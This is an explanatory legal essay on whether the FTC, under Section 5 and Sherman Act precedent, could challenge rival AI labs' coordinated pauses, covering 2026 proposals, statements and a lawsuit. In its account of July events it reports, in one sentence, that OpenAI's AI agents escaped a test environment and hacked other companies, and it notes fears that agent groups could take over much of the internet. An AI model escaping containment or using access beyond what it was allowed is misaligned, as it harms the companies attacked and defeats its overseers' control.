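# Section 5 of the FTC Act and joint AI pauses: could the Federal Trade Commission stop rival labs from holding back models?

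## The FTC, Section 5 and the basic rules on agreements between rivals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US government agency that protects consumers and enforces antitrust law, which keeps companies competing with one another. Congress created it in 1914 through the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 of that Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which include all conduct that violates the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, and some conduct that does not.

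Some researchers want rival AI developers to hold back dangerous models together. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also stop work on similar models, a scheme that Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examined under antitrust law. Any arrangement by which rival developers delay, limit or withhold the training or release of models is a release restraint. Four forms matter here:

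- In a **parallel pause**, several developers stop at about the same time, each by its own decision and without any commitment to the others.
- In a **public offer to pause**, a developer says openly that it will stop if its rivals do.
- In a **signed pause**, developers commit to one another to stop, with terms for starting, checking and ending the pause.
- Under an **audited release condition**, developers agree to hold back any model that a shared outside evaluator has not cleared.

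All of them raise an antitrust question, because competitors who agree to supply less, or to supply it later, normally break the law.

### Who enforces antitrust law

The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice. Their powers overlap, and the two agencies consult each other before either opens an investigation. Each has expertise in particular industries. The FTC says it spends most of its resources on a group of industries that includes computer technology, internet services, health care, food and energy. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, though the FTC can pass it evidence of a crime.

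State attorneys general and private parties can also sue under the Sherman Act, and private parties who win can collect three times their losses. Most antitrust suits are private. But only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), a critical paper from the largest American business lobby, attributes this to Congress's decision to leave the ban on unfair methods of competition out of the statutory definition of "antitrust laws". A customer who objected to an AI pause could therefore complain to the FTC but could not sue under Section 5. If the pause also broke the Sherman Act, the customer could sue under that statute, and an FTC order against the developers would not shield them from the suit.

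### The text of Section 5

Section 5, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The second phrase is the basis of consumer protection law, and Congress has added a test for unfairness there that requires substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid. It has added no such test for unfair methods of competition. The FTC decides case by case what that phrase covers, and the courts review its decisions.

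When the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company is using an unfair method of competition, and thinks a case would serve the public interest, it issues an administrative complaint and holds a hearing. If it finds a violation, it issues a cease-and-desist order, which requires the company to stop the conduct and not repeat it. The company can ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside.

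The FTC's power extends to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few other regulated industries. The U.S. Code defines a corporation as a body that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members". That definition covers public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both take this form. The definition can also cover nonprofits. In *California Dental Association v. FTC*, Justice Souter (1999) held for the Supreme Court that the FTC has jurisdiction over a nonprofit association that provides substantial economic benefit to its for-profit members. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could fall within that ruling if it ran a pause on their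 behalf.

Section 5 may also apply to foreign developers. For foreign commerce other than imports into the United States, the statute requires a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American domestic, import or export trade. A pause that kept models from American customers would probably meet that test.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Much of the content of Section 5 comes from the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890. Section 1 of that act makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. But most enforcement is civil, and prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing.

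A plaintiff has to prove an agreement to win under Section 1. According to the FTC's guidance on price fixing, the agreement may be written, verbal or "inferred from conduct", for example where competitors behave identically for no independent business reason and other evidence also suggests an agreement. Similar behaviour alone is not enough. A drought that cuts the wheat harvest, for instance, raises every farmer's price without any agreement between them.

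The plaintiff also has to show that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably, because the Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw much ordinary business. For example, the FTC points out in its guide to the antitrust laws that two people who form a partnership have agreed to stop competing with each other, but the partnership may be lawful. Courts have two main ways of identifying unreasonable restraints.

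Under the **per se rule**, plain agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets are illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. The plaintiff only has to prove the agreement, and the defendants cannot argue that their prices were fair or that competition had become ruinous. In one of the FTC's own examples, a group of competing optometrists agreed to stay out of a vision-care network, and to refuse its patients, until it paid them more. The network eventually raised its rates. The FTC treated the agreement as illegal price fixing, and under the per se rule it would not have mattered whether the old rates were too low.

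The **rule of reason** weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, most agreements are judged under this test, which requires detailed evidence about the defendants' market power and the agreement's effects. The FTC adds that the agreement must be reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits. In *California Dental*, the association restricted how its member dentists could advertise, and the court of appeals condemned the restrictions after a "quick look", a shortened inquiry for restraints whose harm is obvious. The Supreme Court required a fuller inquiry because it thought the harm was far from obvious, since limits on advertising might protect patients from misleading claims.

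The choice between the tests often decides the case. Developers who had signed a pause could not present their safety reasons under the per se rule, but they could under the rule of reason if they connected safety to some benefit to competition.

### Why an agreement to limit output is like price fixing

Rivals can raise prices by agreeing to supply less, because customers then bid against one another for what remains. A law that banned only agreements on price would be easy to evade, so the FTC describes an agreement to restrict production, sales or output as "just as illegal" as direct price fixing.

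The FTC has applied this rule to competitors whose immediate aim was something other than a higher price. In 2004 Puerto Rico enacted Law 278, an environmental law that required everyone from importer to end user to pay a deposit of 50 cents on each quart of lubricant, refundable once the used oil reached an authorised collection centre. The industry lobbied against the law and won a delay until March 31, 2006. According to the FTC's complaint, as that date approached, American Petroleum Company and several competitors agreed to stop importing lubricants for as long as the law was in effect, and they warned the public to expect shortages. The legislature repealed the law that December.

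In June 2007 the FTC charged American Petroleum under Section 5 with a per se illegal boycott. The company settled without admitting a violation and accepted a 20-year order against agreeing with other sellers to limit supply. An ordinary cartel cuts supply so that customers will pay more, whereas these importers cut supply so that the hardship to customers would push the legislature to repeal Law 278. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) treats this difference as irrelevant. The companies were free to lobby, but not by agreeing to withhold goods. The FTC also refused to consider whether repeal might have been good for consumers, because the legality of a restraint "cannot turn on the wisdom or efficiency" of the policy that the companies are trying to change.

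The case is a limited guide to AI. It settled, so no court tested the FTC's analysis. The FTC also relied on the importers' financial stake to distinguish them from participants in a purely political boycott, which the First Amendment protects. Developers who feared a catastrophe would be more sympathetic defendants than the importers. Still, under the FTC's position, they would struggle to argue that their agreement was lawful simply because they did not want to raise prices.

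Felstead similarly sees a "considerable risk" that a court would treat a contract between AI developers to pause as an output restriction and condemn it per se, because they would be agreeing to curtail research, development and supply. Felstead is a lawyer who favours such cooperation and wants Congress to protect it. Felstead (2026) later suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause might be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but repeated that it could readily count as a restriction on output. A pause that covered only training would still face this problem, since the model in training is a future product. The FTC lists R&D plans, as well as production quotas, among the subjects that may draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them.

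Per se treatment is likely for a signed pause but not certain. Courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, or in industries where the product could not exist unless competitors cooperated. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play one another without common rules. The NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the limits, still lost. Felstead thinks that developers who used an independent auditor with objective tests could make a "colourable" argument for the same treatment. That argument would help an audited release condition more than a bare promise to stop. The analogy with sport looks weak to the extent that developers can and do release models without one another's agreement.

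### Two routes through Section 5

The FTC can use Section 5 against a release restraint in two ways.

One is to enforce the standards of the Sherman Act. The FTC cannot bring Sherman Act cases directly, but the Supreme Court has held that every violation of that Act is also an unfair method of competition. The FTC can therefore charge a price-fixing agreement under Section 5 and prove it much as the Justice Department would under Section 1. In the lubricants case, for example, the complaint alleged a violation of Section 5, but the legal analysis rested largely on Sherman Act precedents. In a memo on its powers, revised in July 2025, the FTC (2025) extends the same principle to violations of the Clayton Act, the 1914 statute that covers mergers and other practices.

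The other is a standalone Section 5 claim, in which the FTC argues that conduct is an unfair method of competition even if it breaks no other antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service says this extra authority covers certain practices that violate the "spirit" of the Sherman Act. How far it extends has long been disputed, and federal appeals courts have rejected several of the FTC's attempts to use it.

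The FTC could challenge a signed pause through the Sherman Act route. The developers' signatures would prove the agreement, so the dispute would be over whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applied. The FTC could challenge an audited release condition in the same way if the developers had agreed on it with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor would make the agreement less obvious, but Felstead warns that they may still work as a joint restraint if one company's failed test obliges another to stop. In these cases the FTC would have little need for a standalone claim.

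The FTC would need a standalone Section 5 claim where an agreement is missing or hard to prove. A true parallel pause involves no agreement, and Felstead sees little risk in it under Section 1. A public offer to pause is harder to classify. If no rival accepts it, there is no agreement, so Section 1 does not normally apply. But the FTC has brought standalone cases over invitations to collude, which are proposals to a rival to restrict competition, whether or not the rival accepts. Its price-fixing guidance gives the example of a company publicly announcing that it is willing to raise prices if its rival does the same. A developer that announces it will stop training if its rivals stop is making much the same offer, but about output instead of price.

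## What AI companies have said and signed about holding back models

From June 2026, the leaders of several rival AI developers publicly called for slower AI development, and in September some of them signed an accord at the White House. Their main promises concern inspections and internal controls and do not oblige any company to delay a model.

### Anthropic's conditional offer to pause

On June 4 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. Anthropic said that AI had not reached this point but was already speeding up AI development. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The company warned that small flaws in today's models could compound as those models built the next ones, until people lost control of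 them. According to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first frontier lab, or developer of the most advanced models, to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Anthropic then said that if systems existed to check on its rivals, it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" as long as the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reads this as a market leader stating that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors do the same. The wording is a little weaker than that, because Anthropic gave a forecast rather than a promise, and nobody can meet its condition until someone builds the verification systems. Still, a rival who read the sentence would learn what Anthropic wanted and what it was offering in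 return.

Anthropic also said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. They would need to settle "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, because this "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to deliberate.

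In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprinted, the company promised to research the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would need. It also said it would spend the coming months organising conversations about coordination with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies. An antitrust lawyer would worry most about the conversations with other AI companies, because rivals would be discussing how much to produce.

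### The July statement

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures.

The signatories wrote that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

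The AI workers promised nothing about their own models. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they also did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The statement still matters legally because several of its signatories have some influence over what their companies build. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the endorsement, which said that AI development might one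 day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Asking the government to act is lawful lobbying, but at least one signatory wanted to go further. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that labs should "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government became involved. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They were asking competitors to agree on how fast to develop their products, and a request from state lawmakers does not exempt anyone from federal antitrust law.

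### Amodei's essay of September 12 and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei went further than the July statement. He argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

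The essay proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
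3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. That commitment does not delay any release, because the evaluators check and report, and Amodei did not give them a veto. But it would provide some of the verification that was missing when Anthropic made its offer in June. If every developer admitted evaluators, each could find out whether the others had stopped.

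The second step raises the antitrust problem, because an agreement between competitors to limit the rate of progress would be a release restraint. Amodei recognised this, writing that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He suggested that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" even if it did not take part in them. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This is milder than a halt, but antitrust law would still apply because a slower schedule can also restrict output.

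Three rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also welcomed the idea of a federal framework of safety requirements, but did not think OpenAI needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, supported Amodei's concerns, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

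The firmest result of the exchange was therefore a promise from each of two competitors to let in evaluators. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is vaguer than promising to slow down. Whether such an exchange can amount to an agreement or an invitation to collude is a separate legal question.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies undertook to:

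- implement "robust internal controls";
- work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls are working;
- set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

None of these steps requires a company to hold back a model. The external auditor assesses the company's controls, and the results go to the company's own board, which can release the model anyway. Rugaber and colleagues also don't mention any requirement that the companies share an auditor.

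By Trump's account, the accord is not legally enforceable. When asked whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, ABC News reported in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The signatories left open turning the steps into law later. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

The accord also does not seem to be a plan to slow down. Trump said the same day that the government would not limit AI development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So although rival developers signed a joint document about safety, it gives the FTC little to challenge as a restriction on output.

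Since then Amodei has put more weight on legislation. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, proposed principles for a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies obeying a binding legal requirement are not conspiring with one another.

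The same essay might make a rival that had considered accepting Anthropic's June offer wonder whether it still stands. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) criticises Amodei for calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

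### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, before the White House meeting, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies have already made an illegal agreement, and they want to represent all paying subscribers to those services nationwide. Meta is not a defendant, although some of its senior researchers signed the July statement.

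Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly on September 12, through Amodei's essay and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July statement. In their view, an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, because subscribers get less for their money.

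The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint.

So far the suit adds little to the public record. Huamani's account of the complaint mentions public statements, but no private meeting, contract or delayed model. When Huamani reported on the case on September 19, the day after it was filed, the companies had not responded to requests for comment and no court had tested the allegations. If a judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which would also interest the FTC because they might show whether the companies had discussed anything more definite in private.

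### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

The 2026 statements leave open how developers would hold back a model. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a more detailed design in 2023, which ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. Earlier calls for a moratorium on frontier AI had not been linked to such tests. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

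The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
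5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step makes the scheme collective. Without it, a developer that found a danger would stop while its rivals carried on towards it.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, which differ in how firmly the developers commit. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In a stricter version, the developers make a formal agreement with each other. In another, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

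Felstead warns that commitments, notice, verification and penalties for cheating make it more likely that everyone will stop, but also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement and show what its terms were.

### The four forms of release restraint in practice

Two hypothetical rival developers, Alder and Birch, can show how the four forms of release restraint work. Each is training a new model.

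In a **parallel pause**, both stop but neither owes the other anything:

1. Discovery: Alder finds that its model can break into computer networks, and suspends training.
2. Publication: Alder publishes its test results so that customers and researchers can see them.
3. Separate decision: Birch reads the results, tests its own model, finds a similar problem and also suspends training.
4. Separate restart: Alder resumes in March and Birch in May, each when it is satisfied with its own repairs.

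Birch reacted to what Alder did, but it was free to carry on. This corresponds to the loosest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

OpenAI has held back models on its own. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its model training, and in late September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions would form part of a parallel pause if rivals stopped at about the same time for their own reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has hoped for something similar. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected "voluntary slowdowns" to become common until developers had shared safety standards. Setting those standards together would go beyond a parallel pause.

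A **public offer to pause** makes one developer's decision depend on another's:

1. Offer: Alder announces that it will stop training if Birch does the same and lets inspectors confirm it.
2. Waiting: Alder continues to train its model.
3. Response: Birch either ignores the offer, in which case nothing changes, or announces that it accepts, and both companies stop.

The announcement alone is enough for this form. If Birch accepts, the two companies may have made an agreement without signing anything. Anthropic's June essay is the closest real example, although Anthropic named no rival and gave no date. Its September promise to admit evaluators was different because it did not depend on what anyone else did.

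In a **signed pause**, the developers settle the terms in advance and bind themselves to follow them:

1. Trigger: Alder and Birch sign a contract under which both must stop if either company's model can design its own successor without human help.
2. Notice: Alder's model passes that point, and Alder tells Birch within a day.
3. Stop: both companies suspend training, including Birch, whose model is less capable.
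4. Checks: inspectors visit both companies' data centres and examine their computing records.
5. End: training resumes when an agreed panel finds that the safeguards are good enough. A company that restarts early pays a penalty.

These terms answer Anthropic's questions about what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides. Rival developers signed the White House accord, but its reported steps include no trigger, no duty to stop and no rule for restarting.

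An **audited release condition** lets training continue and restricts what happens to the finished model:

1. Agreement: Alder and Birch agree not to release any new model until the same outside evaluator has cleared it.
2. Test: each company submits its finished model, and the evaluator applies the same published standard to both.
3. Result: Birch's model passes and goes on sale. Alder's fails, so Alder holds it back.
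4. Repair: Alder fixes the problem and submits the model again.

Here Alder's failure does not stop Birch, so customers lose access only to the model that failed. In Alaga and Schuett's stricter version, which has a shared auditor, one developer's failure would also make the others pause work on similar models.

The embedded evaluators and the accord's external auditors could provide some of the staff and expertise for an audited release condition. The developers would still have to choose a common evaluator and promise not to release a model without the evaluator's approval.

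## How far "unfair methods of competition" reaches beyond the Sherman Act

If developers have made no agreement, the FTC would have to rely on a standalone Section 5 claim. Its chances would depend on how far "unfair methods of competition" covers conduct that breaks no other antitrust law. Congress left that question open in 1914. The Supreme Court gave the FTC wide latitude in decisions up to 1972, but federal appeals courts rejected three of its standalone cases between 1980 and 1984. Lawyers have argued about the question ever since.

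### Why Congress chose an open phrase

By 1914 many members of Congress were unhappy with the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court had announced the rule of reason in its 1911 decision against Standard Oil, and legislators feared that judges would decide for themselves which restraints to allow. Senators complained in a 1913 report that under this rule "the court does not administer the law, but makes the law". The FTC's Republican chairman adds in a speech, *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), that Congress was also dissatisfied with the Justice Department's enforcement. Congress responded with two statutes. The Clayton Act banned particular practices, while the Federal Trade Commission Act created a new enforcer and gave it a general ban to apply.

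The first draft of that ban covered "unfair competition". Common-law courts already used this term, mostly for sellers who passed off their goods as a rival's. Senator Reed of Missouri warned that judges would give the statute that meaning. Senator Hollis proposed "unfair methods of competition" to avoid the familiar term.

Congress also considered listing the banned practices. The Senate committee decided against a list because there were "too many unfair practices to define", and if the law named twenty, businesses could invent others. The negotiators of the final text agreed that defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task". They preferred to have "an administrative body of practical men" apply the general rule to particular businesses "with the least risk of interfering with legitimate business operations". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Federal Trade Commission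 v. Texaco, Inc* (1968).

Senator Albert Cummins, one of the bill's main supporters, said "the only purpose" of Section 5 was to prevent things that the antitrust law could not. Khan, then the FTC's Democratic chair, relies on this remark in her November 2022 statement, *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*. She and Ferguson give much the same account of why Congress acted. The history is good evidence that Congress wanted Section 5 to cover more than the Sherman Act, but much weaker evidence of how far beyond it Congress meant to go. An AI pause does not escape Section 5 just because nobody in 1914 imagined one. But the negotiators expected the FTC to leave legitimate business alone, and a company that holds back a product it considers dangerous has a good claim to be doing legitimate business.

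### How the Supreme Court widened the FTC's power

The Supreme Court at first read "unfair methods of competition" narrowly. In *Gratz* (1920), it confined Section 5 to practices already regarded as immoral, such as fraud, or as dangerous to competition. In *Raladam* (1931), a case about deceptive marketing of a health cure, it required the FTC to show that the practice harmed competition as well as customers.

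The Court changed course in *Keppel* (1934). Keppel sold penny sweets in packs that tempted children to gamble, because a few packs contained extra sweets or a prize. Any rival could have kept up by selling similar packs, so the practice did not shut anyone out of the market. The Court still upheld the FTC's order and refused to confine Section 5 to "fixed and unyielding categories".

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Motion Picture Advertising Service Co., Inc* (1953), the Court added that the FTC could act early. The company made advertising films and paid cinemas to show them. Many of its contracts barred the cinema from showing anyone else's advertising films, some for as long as five years. It had exclusive contracts with almost 40% of the cinemas in its area, and together with three other distributors it had exclusive contracts with about three quarters of the American cinemas that showed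 such films. Some competitors went out of business because they could not find cinemas to show their films. The FTC limited exclusive contracts to one year, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court wrote that Congress had designed Section 5 "to stop in their incipiency" practices that would violate the Sherman or Clayton Act when "full blown".

The Court did not need this principle to decide the case, because it also concluded that the Sherman Act prohibited the contracts. But later decisions treated the principle as settled. The principle fits a public offer to pause better than a parallel pause. If Birch accepts Alder's offer, the two companies have agreed to restrict output, so the offer is an early stage of something that is probably illegal. A parallel pause has no obvious illegal later stage, since there is still no agreement if a third company decides on its own to stop too.

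*Motion Picture Advertising* offers the FTC another argument against a parallel pause. The FTC did not charge the four distributors with conspiracy, yet the Court counted all their contracts when it assessed how much of the market was closed to newcomers. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that, without a conspiracy, the Court had never combined separate companies' contracts to find a Sherman Act violation. The FTC could cite the majority opinion if several developers' separate pauses together kept better models from customers. However, each distributor had signed restrictive contracts with cinemas, whereas a developer that simply stops training has not bound anyone.

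*Federal Trade Commission v. Brown Shoe Co., Inc.* (1966) reduced what the FTC had to prove. Brown, the country's second-largest shoe manufacturer, offered more than 650 independent shops benefits such as architectural plans, help from a field representative and cheaper group insurance. In return, the shops agreed to concentrate on Brown's shoes and not to stock conflicting lines. The shops bought about 75% of their shoes from Brown.

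Under the Clayton Act, the FTC would have had to prove that these arrangements might substantially lessen competition. The Supreme Court held that Section 5 did not require this proof. It was enough that the programme conflicted with a central antitrust policy of keeping buyers free to choose in an open market. *Brown Shoe* is the strongest precedent for a standalone claim because the FTC won without proving that the conduct violated any other law.

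The Court used its broadest language in *Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). The company sold Green Stamps to supermarkets and petrol stations, which gave them to shoppers to exchange for gifts. When independent businesses began to trade stamps or accept them as payment, Sperry & Hutchinson threatened or sued them, and nearly all stopped. The FTC ordered the company to stop suppressing this trade. An appeals court set the order aside because the FTC had not shown that the conduct violated the letter or the spirit of the antitrust laws.

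The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit, holding that the FTC, "like a court of equity", could consider public values beyond the antitrust laws. But the Court did not uphold the FTC's order. The agency's opinion had relied only on the usual antitrust reasons, and before the Supreme Court it no longer argued that the company had violated the letter or spirit of those laws. Its lawyers instead argued that the conduct was unfair to consumers, but the Court would not let them replace the agency's reasoning on appeal. The case went back to the FTC and, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out, ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the conduct was unfair under the wider standard.

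### The appeals court defeats of 1980 to 1984

The FTC tried to use this wider authority, and in the early 1980s appeals courts became much less accommodating.

The first case, *Official Airline Guides, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), concerned Donnelley, which published the only guide that combined the schedules of all American passenger airlines. The guide listed connecting flights for the large certificated carriers but not for small commuter airlines. A traveller looking for a route from Los Angeles to Rutland, Vermont, would see a connection through Boston on the large carriers, but not a commuter connection through New York or Hartford that might be more convenient. In 1975 large and commuter airlines both served 432 pairs of cities. Donnelley later added the missing flights, which cost $6,000 in total.

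The FTC reasoned that a monopolist must not arbitrarily favour some customers over others if this puts the others at a serious competitive disadvantage. Donnelley did not own an airline and had nothing to gain from weakening the commuter carriers, but in the FTC's view it had still harmed competition among airlines for no good reason.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, accepted that Donnelley had injured competition and acted arbitrarily, but set the FTC's order aside because the Supreme Court had long recognised a company's right to choose whom it deals with. The court held that even a monopolist keeps that right if it does not act coercively and has no purpose of restraining competition or expanding its monopoly. It said the FTC's theory would give the agency "too much power to substitute its own business judgment" for the company's. For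 example, the FTC might force a town's only supermarket to stock Green Giant vegetables as well as Birdseye.

This decision helps a developer that withholds a model on its own. The court allowed a directory publisher to leave out flights without a good reason, so a developer that has a good reason should be able to leave a product unreleased. The protection weakens if the developer withholds the model to get its rivals to stop too, because the FTC could call that a purpose to restrain competition. The decision does not protect a signed pause agreement at all, since the court distinguished Donnelley's conduct from cases in which companies had jointly refused to deal with others.

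*Boise Cascade Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a Ninth Circuit decision, is closer to a parallel pause because several rivals had behaved in the same way. Five companies that produced more than half of the plywood sheathing made in the American South all calculated their prices as though the plywood had travelled by rail from the Pacific Northwest, although most of it came by truck from southern mills. The practice had begun when western mills dominated the market, and it helped buyers compare prices. By the 1970s, according to the FTC, southern and western plywood no longer competed in the South, and the shared formula mainly discouraged southern mills from competing on freight costs.

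The FTC relied on the five companies' parallel conduct, without proving that they had agreed to use the formula. It argued that an industry-wide artificial freight charge must keep prices higher than they would otherwise be. The companies replied that their prices still rose and fell with demand, and that they merely stated them in a form buyers liked.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies because the FTC had "little more than a theory" about the effect on prices. Buyers telephoned different mills to find the best offer, and the FTC had not shown that the mills' offers matched exactly. No buyer testified against the practice. The companies' economist testified that it did not affect prices, and the FTC called no expert of its own. The court held that the FTC had to prove either collusion or an actual effect on competition. It refused to let the FTC rely on the incipiency principle instead,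 saying that this would "blur the distinction between guilty and innocent commercial behavior". But it left open whether parallel conduct could violate Section 5 if the FTC proved an anticompetitive effect.

The FTC lost a third time in *Ethyl* (1984), when the Second Circuit required more than a bad market outcome to call the companies' independent conduct unfair.

### The claim against Amazon's Project Nessie

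In 2023 the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in the federal court in Seattle. Most of the case concerns monopolisation, which the Sherman Act bans, but one count relies on Section 5 alone. That count concerns Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm that Amazon had used in its online shop. The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products for which other shops would probably match an Amazon price rise, and that Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high if the others followed. The FTC says this cost American households more than $1 billion, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust suit won't be heard until late 2026*.

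The FTC does not allege that Amazon made an agreement with the other retailers. *Much Ado About Nothing* (2024), a critique of the case by the technology think tank ITIF, describes the theory as tacit coordination, in which each company adjusts to what it expects the others to do and customers pay more without any deal between the companies.

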